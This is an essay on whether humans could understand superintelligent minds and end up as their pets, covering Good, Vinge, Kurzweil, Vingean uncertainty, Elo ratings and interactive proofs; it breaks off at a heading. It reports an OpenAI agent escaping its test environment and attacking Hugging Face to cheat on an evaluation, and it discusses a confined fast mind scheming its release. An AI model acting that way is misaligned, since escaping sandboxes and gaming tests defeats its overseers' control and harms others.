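# Whether humans could understand the minds that follow a technological singularity, and whether humans would become their pets

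## The singularity and two claims about what follows it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces intelligence greater than any human's and rapid change follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term in this sense in the early 1980s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

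Two claims often accompany the idea of a technological singularity. The first is that unenhanced humans could not understand the minds that emerge. Unenhanced humans are people whose minds have not been extended by implants, biological changes or transfer to a computer. The second claim is that humans would live as the pets of those minds. Both claims rely on a comparison with animals. A goldfish, for example, does not understand its owner, who decides whether to keep it.

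### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The reasoning is older than the name. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser finds a more specific mechanism in a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good gave it its lasting form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The central passage is short, and both Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quote it. In steps, it runs:

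1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
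5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good asserted that step 4 "unquestionably" follows from step 3, and Chalmers gives an argument for it. If humans design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, this means it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each new machine.

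This gives a rising sequence but does not establish how large the steps are. A sequence can rise forever without going far. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first. In a 2007 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared a real explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is below one, the process dies out. Good's steps do not establish whether the average would exceed one. That probably depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out.

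Chalmers adds two conditions that Good left unstated. First, intelligence must be comparable between systems, or "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no meaning. Second, nothing must stop the machines from using their abilities, as a war, a ban on the research, or the machines' own lack of interest could.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent paper from the research group Forethought, splits Good's single loop into three: AI improves software, AI improves chip technology, and AI expands chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a factory. If software improvements alone were too weak to sustain an explosion, the other loops might still sustain a slower one.

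The end product would be a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The gap between AI+ and AI++ matters a great deal to whether humans could understand such machines. A machine slightly better than the best scientist at everything might be no harder to follow than a very good scientist, but nobody knows whether the same is true of AI++.

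### Three meanings of one word

Some writers use "singularity" to mean something other than the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools and complained that people kept conflating them.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, change accelerates because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He expects humans to merge with their machines as this happens, so the superior minds he predicts would largely be our own.

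People who see smooth trends in history tend to predict dates for future events, and their predictions have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. In 1996, Yudkowsky extrapolated from hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he had disowned that estimate by the time Chalmers wrote. Chalmers thought that software was the bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

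The intelligence explosion is the process Good described, and Chalmers treats it as the core sense of "singularity". Unlike accelerating change, it has a definite cause, which is that machines design their successors, and it need not follow a smooth curve.

Vinge instead used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point in the future when "our old models must be discarded" because we can no longer use them to predict what will happen. He thought greater-than-human intelligence would bring this about, and he listed four ways it might arise: computers might "wake up"; large networks, together with their users, might do the same; interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history in the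 1950s, but von Neumann seemed to mean very fast ordinary progress. Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman minds, and that without them there would only be an overabundance of technology.

The three ideas support one another in their moderate forms but, as Yudkowsky points out, conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. A firm believer in the prediction horizon would object that nobody can forecast what such machines will do, while a firm believer in the intelligence explosion would object that progress will be much faster than that.

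The claims about understanding and pets both require a mind superior to human minds. Accelerating change alone could bewilder people without producing such a mind. But neither claim requires an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence that engineers developed gradually over two hundred years would raise the same questions, though people would have longer to think about them.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

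In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, such as x = 0 in Kurzweil's example, y = 1/x. When x is 0.01, y is 100; when x is 0.0001, y is 10,000. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. Astrophysicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole, where theory predicts infinite density. An event horizon surrounds the centre. No light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there.

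Kurzweil and Vinge both deny that intelligence or technology will become infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil describes exponential growth, in which a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite in any given year, unlike 1/x, which goes to infinity as x falls to zero. He writes that growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", and that the apparent break in history is how the change would look to unenhanced humans.

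Chalmers imagines a case that does run to infinity. A machine takes two years to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and works twice as fast. The successor needs one year to produce the next machine, that one needs six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers points out, but machines could still reach whatever physical limits there are on speed and intelligence, and human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

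Vinge addressed the misreading in 1998, when he answered a set of commentaries on his essay. He conceded that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably that it suggests something going infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He had borrowed it from general relativity to mark "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over.

Whether a model fails in this way depends on who holds it. Vinge had used the term "singularity" on a panel at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982, where, he recalled, the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec thought that people who took part in the change would find it smooth, and said, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge's recollection comes from a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. Vinge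 granted that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if humans became smarter on the way. The claim about understanding therefore has to specify unenhanced humans, because otherwise anyone could avoid it by supposing that humans had been enhanced.

### The question in late 2026

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, about four years of that window remain. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, believes that the change has begun. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*. He was using the phrase more loosely than Vinge would have, because in the same post he says humanity is still "close to building" superintelligence and forecasts daily life in the 2030s, which nobody could do from behind a true prediction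 horizon. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. That month an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, did not think this amounted to a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. He would look for machines that choose their own goals and sustain themselves. Good and Vinge considered only ability, and by their measure AI systems have overtaken people in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but not in virtually all of them.

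### Why each claim needs its own argument

Incomprehension and dependence can easily occur without each other, though the comparison with animals makes them look like a single condition. Crows live in cities without understanding how the cities work, and nobody keeps them. A political prisoner may understand his jailers very well and still depend on them for every meal.

The claim about understanding concerns what a human mind can grasp, and with how much time and help. In 1998 Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This careful version is milder than the slogan, because being less understandable is a matter of degree. An argument that progress would become less understandable does not by itself show that humans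 could not understand these minds at all.

The claim about pets concerns the new minds' power and motives. A pet here means a being kept for attachment or pleasure, which depends on its keeper without controlling the terms. For humans to become pets, the new minds would need to control the conditions of human life and want humans around for company or amusement rather than work. Humans might simply be neighbours to minds that lacked this control, and if the minds had no wish to keep them, they might die out or live on with nobody looking after them. Vinge thought physical extinction possible. In his most hopeful scenario, the people who stayed unaltered could aim for no more than benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being in charge.

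Vinge also did not think the animal comparison settled the matter. In a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, he wrote that people fear the post-human era because "they reason by analogy with our human treatment of the dumb animals". He preferred to think about bacteria, which pass genes to one another across a huge range of types, so that even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. He imagined superhuman minds that merge and divide in a similar way, and nobody knows whether such minds would keep pets.

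The two claims are also in tension. Wanting to keep a pet is a familiar human motive, and predicting that a superintelligence would share it assumes some knowledge of what a superintelligence would want. Someone who believes such minds are wholly beyond human understanding can't consistently make that prediction. To hold both claims, they would have to allow that humans might understand a superior mind in some respects but not others, for instance by knowing what it wants without being able to follow how it thinks.

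## What it means to understand a more intelligent mind

People often know what someone wants without being able to follow how that person thinks. "Understanding" covers several kinds of knowledge, and it is common to have some of them without the others. Six matter to the question of whether humans could understand a superintelligence:

1. Predicting what a mind will do. A station guard who sees the same man board the 8:10 train every morning can predict that he will board it tomorrow, and may have no idea where he is going or why.
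2. Predicting the results of what it does. A patient cannot say where the surgeon will cut next, but can expect to wake up without an appendix.
3. Knowing its goals and general design. Engineers who build two identical chess programs know what both are trying to achieve and how they search for moves, but not which will win when they play each other.
4. Checking its conclusions. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, if a quantum computer found the factors of a 5,000-digit number, someone who had never heard of quantum mechanics could still check them. Multiplying the factors together is enough.
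5. Following its reasoning. An amateur who reads a grandmaster's notes on a finished game can see why each move was good, though he would not have predicted the moves.
6. Knowing what its experience is like. Anyone who has had toothache knows roughly what it is like for a world chess champion to have one, which is no help in guessing the champion's next move.

Someone who says that humans could not understand a superintelligence might mean any of these kinds of understanding, and an argument against one kind may not apply to the others. The best-known argument is about predicting what a mind will do.

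### Unpredictable moves and a predictable winner

In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You presumably can't play that well, so you can't predict its move in every position.

Yudkowsky named the general rule after Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, holds that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The rule does not apply to tic-tac-toe, because people can learn to play it perfectly. In chess, programmers who want a superhuman player must give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided.

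The principle still allows many single moves to be predicted, such as an obvious recapture. It also concerns prediction in advance, so it leaves open how much people could understand afterwards. And it assumes limited time. One reader of the article objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and obtain every move exactly. That is right in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person who needed a minute for each would take some 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The person would then have the move, but would probably understand little better why it was good.

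If a player's moves are unpredictable, it is not obvious what it means to believe that the player is strong. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a weak player watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. The weak player can guess the next move only by looking for the best one he can find himself, so his guess is the same whoever's turn it is. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, but it makes him expect the game to end in a winning position for Kasparov.

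Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict each turn, but you are confident enough of arriving to get in the car. For that, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but not where in the city the journey begins.

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's exact actions but still able to predict something about their results. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that the more capable we think an agent is, the less sure we are of its next action and the surer we are of the outcome. The article rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen had also resisted in their 1998 comments on Vinge.

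Predicting the outcome of a game is separate from predicting its individual moves. Yudkowsky shows this by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn of a game against Deep Blue, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue chooses its move by lottery, using the probabilities you wrote down. On any single turn, you have the same expectations about Deep Blue's move and RandomBlue's, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

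A surprising move from Deep Blue should also make you expect the game to go worse for you, while one from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if you thought that move unlikely, it has probably found something you missed. RandomBlue picks its move by lottery, so an unlikely move is probably a bad one. The two cases can differ only because you lack the computing power to work out where every line of play leads.

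Unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* noticed that an opponent who moves completely at random produces a similar pattern. You never know what he will do, but you are fairly sure you will win, and each surprise makes you surer. An observer who has seen only a few baffling moves may not be able to tell whether the opponent is intelligent or moving at random, and has to look at the record of past games.

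Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that any of this was remarkable. One pointed out that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom if you know how likely it is to go left or right at each bounce. But the same information about each of Kasparov's moves would not tell you that he will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to.

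A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at about that temperature, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This comparison seems right, and it makes Vingean uncertainty much less mysterious. A result is predictable when a system selects its actions to produce that result and can adjust them as circumstances change. A thermostat does this for temperature without any intelligence, and a superintelligence could do it for far more things.

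### How predictable the winner is

Chess has a way to put numbers on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 800 points, −d/400 is −2, and 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 99 points, perhaps from 98 wins and two draws.

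| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or moves, so someone who barely knows how the pieces move can use it to predict the winner of a lopsided match about as well as a grandmaster would. People often put the best programs 700 or 800 points ahead of the best humans, but the figure is rough because the two rarely play rated games against each other. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games. Its writer would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single one. He is this confident even though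 he thinks some of AlphaZero's moves are beyond the comprehension of the smartest humans.

The formula works only because chess results are consistent across pairs of players. It implies that when two players' ratings differ by d points, the ratio of their expected scores is 10^(d/400), so a lead of 400 points gives a ratio of 10 to 1. If Ann leads Bob by 400 and Bob leads Carol by 400, the ratio for Ann against Carol should be 100 to 1, even if they have never met. The formula would fail for rock-paper-scissors players who each always make the same choice, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

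Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is largely an argument about this. Mr. Humman, a vain amateur, gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master. A townswoman tells him he would need a rating of 2330 to have those odds against a player rated 2400, which agrees with the Elo formula. Humman objects that no single number inside a player's head determines how well he plays, because some people are better at one tactic and some at another, and anyone can sleep badly. She answers that ratings are consistent with all of this. They require only that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third, which happens to be true of chess.

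### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

The rules of chess define the goal, and Yudkowsky says the outcome of Kasparov's game is predictable because the observer knows what Kasparov is aiming at. Suppose instead that a chess master might want to win, to lose quickly, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. His skill makes it likely that he will get what he wants, but an observer who doesn't know what he wants can predict almost nothing about how the game will end. Humans would be in the same position with a superintelligence whose goals they didn't know. They could be confident that it would succeed and still have little idea what would happen to them.

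An observer could still learn something about a more intelligent mind. Arbital describes people who find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they may recognize its metal pipes as a durable way to carry something and its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity. They may then conclude that a very capable designer built it. Almost any purpose requires energy, so observers can be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. They can also study what the agent has achieved so far. If its past results share a simple description, that may well be its goal, but several goals usually fit the same record. A player who has won every game may care about winning or about prize money, and observers can't tell which until someone offers him more money to lose.

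Chess also restricts what the players can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds, so that it has options we would not think of. This depends on the domain. A novice cannot anticipate all of a modern chess program's strategies on the board, but can easily anticipate its behavior in the wider world, knowing, for example, that it will not knock the pieces over.

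That confidence depends on the program staying inside the game. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. But every game is played on some physical object, and if the program could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human, it would have moves that no analysis of the grid would reveal. The OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 found options outside the game its testers had set.

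An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people overall. It may just search among possibilities that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most stories of AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind. He reserves the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that knows facts we don't and uses them to form plans we could not recognize as good. For example, people in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have seen the point of running river water over its surfaces, but they would not have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

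However, the sketch is baffling only if nobody explains it or switches the machine on. An eleventh-century householder could have felt the cold air, and a patient teacher could probably have taught him why it was cold. Strong uncontainability therefore concerns what people can recognize in advance with the knowledge they have, and does not show that they could never learn to follow the plan.

Chess has no hidden information, and its rules are fixed and known. Outside chess, some systems, such as the weather, are chaotic, which means that tiny uncertainties grow until prediction fails. AI Impacts, a research group, calculated that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disc. No mind, however intelligent, could predict the path further ahead than that. But a good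 player can still keep the ball in play by watching it and using the flippers. Chaos would be a serious obstacle to a superintelligence that had to plan everything in advance, but much less so if it could observe what happened and adjust.

Strength also predicts a winner only when the contestants are unequal. If two equally able superintelligences wanted incompatible things, the formula would give each an expected score of 0.50, and humans could know a lot about both without knowing which would win.

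One chess player can simply be better than another, but outside chess almost everyone knows something that a cleverer person doesn't. In Yudkowsky's story, the visiting master tells Humman that there are surely many things Humman could teach him, but not about chess, because the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth". Such knowledge may not help much against a superintelligence, since its lead would not be confined to one game.

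### Checking an answer without following the reasoning

People would also want to know whether to believe anything a superior mind told them. Computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a "prover" with unlimited computing power tries to convince a "verifier" with little computing power that a statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and asks it questions. In a good procedure, some prover can convince the verifier if the statement is true, but no prover has more than a small chance of doing so if it is false.

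*Interactive proofs*, a chapter from a Princeton University course, opens with an example in which Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi, and Arthur doubts it. While her back is turned, he tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in the left cup, and then she tastes both and names them. If she can't tell them apart, she has a one in two chance of being right each time, and less than a one in a quadrillion chance of being right 50 times in a row. So 50 correct answers in a row give Arthur strong evidence that she can taste the difference, even though he doesn't know how she does it and may never have tasted either drink.

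The same trick works for a question in mathematics. A graph here is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of the dots. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by saying which dot in one corresponds to which dot in the other. To prove that they are not, the prover has to rule out every possible correspondence, and with only 20 dots there are more than two quintillion. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity*, pointed out that before interactive proofs nobody knew an efficient way to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic.

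Call the graphs A and B. The prover says they are not isomorphic. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier makes a copy of the chosen graph, gives its dots new names at random, and sends the copy to the prover.
3. The prover says whether the copy came from A or from B.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin, and rejects the claim if it is wrong.

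For example, let A be a triangle of three dots with a fourth, unconnected dot, and let B be a central dot with lines to three others. Both have four dots and three lines, but only A contains a triangle. Renaming the dots does not change this, so the prover can always tell which one the verifier copied. With hundreds of dots, the difference may be much harder to find, but a prover with unlimited computing power will find it.

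Now suppose the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic. A randomly renamed copy of A then looks exactly like a randomly renamed copy of B. The copy carries no information about the coin, so the prover is right half the time, however intelligent it is. It survives 20 rounds with probability (½)^20, which is 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier only has to toss coins, rename dots and compare answers, and doesn't need to find out how the graphs differ.

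The chapter shows that interaction adds something to ordinary written proof only if the verifier's questions involve randomness. If the questions followed fixed rules, a written transcript would be just as convincing as the conversation.

### How far such checking can go

A theorem from 1990, usually written IP = PSPACE, identifies the questions on which a prover can convince a verifier through conversation. These questions form the class IP. They are exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. So if a computer with modest memory could settle a question by running for longer than the age of the universe, a mind that already had the answer could convince a sceptic in a short conversation.

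The method turns logic into algebra. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression X + Y − XY is then 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose the prover says that exactly three of the four combinations of true and false make "x or y" true. The verifier could check all four, but with 300 variables there would be more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so it deals with one variable at a time:

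1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of Y, with X left open. The honest answer is X + 1. Putting in 0 and 1 for X gives 1 + 2 = 3, as the prover said.
2. The verifier picks a random number for X, say 5, so X + 1 becomes 6. It asks for the expression in Y when X is 5. The honest answer is 5 − 4Y. Putting in 0 and 1 for Y gives 5 + 1 = 6, which agrees.
3. The verifier picks a random number for Y, say 7, so 5 − 4Y becomes −23. It works out X + Y − XY for itself, gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, and accepts.

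A prover who said "four" would have to give a false expression in the first step, such as 2X + 1, which yields 1 + 3 = 4. That expression equals the correct one only when X is 0. When the verifier picks 5, the prover is committed to a total of 11, but the correct total is 6, so it has to lie again. Unless it gets lucky with a random number, the prover must keep lying until the last step, where the verifier does the sum itself and catches the lie. Real versions choose from a vast range of numbers, so such luck is very unlikely. This example only counts combinations, and the full theorem needs further steps of a similar kind.

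Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* retells a story about the result. A grey-bearded man says that he is God and that it is mathematically impossible to beat him at chess when he plays White. A bystander objects that nobody could ever be convinced of this, because there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. But by asking a short series of random questions, each following from the last, the crowd could become as confident as it liked that the man had a winning strategy, or else expose him.

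Theorems of this kind concern problems that can grow to any size, so for chess we have to imagine boards of any size. The blog post *Heh* (2008) notes that a single prover may be unable to convince anyone that it plays perfectly, because games on large boards can go on too long. The theorem applies if there is a reasonable limit on the number of moves. Yuen, in *A visit from Alice and Bob*, adds that it also covers Go with a similar limit, and everything a quantum computer could solve. Two provers who cannot communicate could establish even more, since the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers.

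### What such proofs cannot settle

An interactive proof establishes only the statement being proved. A commenter on Aaronson's fable pointed out that the bearded man might know a trick that wins from the opening position. The crowd would then have excellent evidence that he has a winning strategy, but none that he could handle any other position.

The statement also has to be precise enough for a machine to process. In the comments on *Proving Without Explaining, and Verifying Without Understanding* (2012), Aaronson wrote that the vast majority of mathematical proofs are not in a form that a computer can check. That is changing, and in 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems. But mathematics is the easy case, and nobody knows how to write "this constitution would be good for people" as a formula. If a superintelligence offered a formula and proved it, people would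 still have to judge whether the formula meant what they cared about, because no proof could settle that question.

The procedure also cannot reveal what the prover wants. Its guarantee against false statements holds for every possible strategy, even a hostile prover's, so passing the test is no evidence of goodwill. A prover that meant to harm people could answer every question truthfully and still leave out the fact that would have warned them.

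## Vinge's argument that superhuman minds are unknowable

The rule that Yudkowsky named after Vinge limits only what people can predict about a smarter mind, but Vinge himself claimed much more. In 1995 he told Kevin Kelly of *Wired* that things would be "completely unknowable" once machines became smarter than any human, and that people would be as clueless about the new world as goldfish are about ours.

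Vinge came to this view partly as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology will make possible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version of his essay that he wrote for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described how these writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their strangest ideas millions of years ahead, but their extrapolations now led to superhuman minds within decades, and they did not know what to write after that.

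### The argument in steps

Vinge never laid out his reasoning formally. Pieced together from the essay and the interview, it runs roughly like this:

1. Technology will produce superhuman minds.
2. Some of these minds will differ from human minds in kind, and not only in speed.
3. A lesser mind cannot understand a superior mind that differs from it in kind.
4. So unenhanced humans will not be able to understand some superhuman minds.
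5. Those minds will shape the world, so unenhanced humans will not be able to understand the world either.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because people often understand a thing without understanding its maker. Someone who cannot follow an engineer's calculations can still see that a bridge is for crossing the river. If superhuman minds built things for purposes that people share, people might understand much of what those minds built.

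Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humans. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each new design on living bodies. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected computers to run such trials faster still, making the new era as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. But this argument is mainly about speed. It explains why people might fall behind, but not why they could never understand a particular discovery by studying it afterwards.

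### A dog that thinks very fast

Vinge knew that speed alone would not support his claim, and he gave minds that are only faster than ours their own name. He was arguing with Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, who believed that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you, so that one second for them is eleven and a half days for you. Within a few years of your time, he says, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set you free.

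Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Such a mind might be very dangerous, but it would not be mysterious. It would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one day of our time, so nobody could read the whole transcript, but a reader with the right background could understand any page of it.

Strong superhumanity involves more than faster thinking. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, and offered a comparison: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He expected not, but added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first, so he evidently thought that what mattered was how a mind is built. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) applied the same distinction to people. He wrote that a human mind copied onto a computer and run faster would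 be only weakly superhuman, and would stay within the limits of its "original blueprint" even if it lived forever.

The dog example shows that extra time can't make up for every difference between minds, but it doesn't show that any possible mind stands above humans as humans stand above dogs. There is some reason to doubt that parallel. People have had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years and have gone from stone tools to quantum mechanics, while dogs, which lived beside them for much of that time, have built up nothing comparable. Vinge suspected that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". That may be true of one person, but new people keep joining science, and they can read what others wrote.

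### Goldfish, chimpanzees and butterflies

The goldfish comparison is meant to support the premise that a lesser mind cannot understand a superior one of a different kind. A goldfish cannot understand its owner's mortgage, no matter how the owner explains it.

How bleak this is for humans depends on the choice of animal. In a later message Vinge said the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish)", as if it made little difference which. But a chimpanzee can learn which keeper is kind and which has the keys. If the gap between humans and superhuman minds were like the one between chimpanzees and humans, humans would understand some important things about those minds.

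Even insects may cope with humans better than the comparison suggests. Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the discussion, thought it unfair to say that insects fail to understand people, because insects probably don't understand anything in our sense. He proposed asking instead whether their simple model of the world works on humans. It often does. A butterfly flies away from any large animal, which is sensible because a person may be carrying a net, and lice and cockroaches have thrived among people for thousands of years. By the same reasoning, humans might draw some correct conclusions about superhuman minds without coming close to following their thoughts. This is only modestly reassuring, because simple models can also fail badly, as when a cockroach follows its usual rules and eats poisoned bait.

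### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge's third supporting argument is about communication rather than animals. Humans connect their minds through speech and writing, which carry very little information compared with what goes on inside a brain. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech allows. They could then copy parts of themselves and merge them again, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

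Vinge thought that the ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit minds that can split and merge, because those ideas assume "isolated, immutable minds". If such a mind split into forty copies, each copy read a different book, and all forty then merged, the merged mind would remember reading every book. If one copy had made a promise while it was separate, it would be unclear who had to keep it. Vinge ended the essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what a mind becomes when it has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension".

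These are good reasons to expect minds built very differently from ours. It is less clear that they would be incomprehensible, because Vinge described their main features in a few sentences and readers can follow him. In the 1996 essay where he wrote about bacteria, Vinge offered the business corporation as a familiar model of such minds. Corporations change size, merge and split up, and when one fails, its knowledge often survives in others. People sometimes find corporations confusing, but they study them with some success.

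### The symposium of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea examined more critically than it usually was. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good, Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, all of whom Vinge had drawn on, were invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered the comments, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

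Most people Vinge had talked to doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind. He noticed that these critics were readier to accept the possibility. They most often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Some people worried that the claim discouraged discussion. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who writes about future technology, complained that many conversations stopped as soon as somebody said that nothing could be predicted about the world after a singularity. He compared this to believers ending an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God", and he thought it made people feel helpless. Hanson took up the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke those of his fans who scolded anyone for attempting an analysis. The claim could have these effects and still be true, but they are a good reason to ask for more than an analogy before accepting it.

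Others questioned how soon strong superhumanity would arrive. The philosopher Max More agreed that a dog that thought very fast still could not play chess. But he saw no reason to expect machines with human-level minds to quickly find a way to build higher ones, since human scientists had not yet managed it. He thought it might take decades or centuries. If More is right, the question of whether humans could understand such minds would arise later but would not change.

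### Hanson: goldfish do not understand anything

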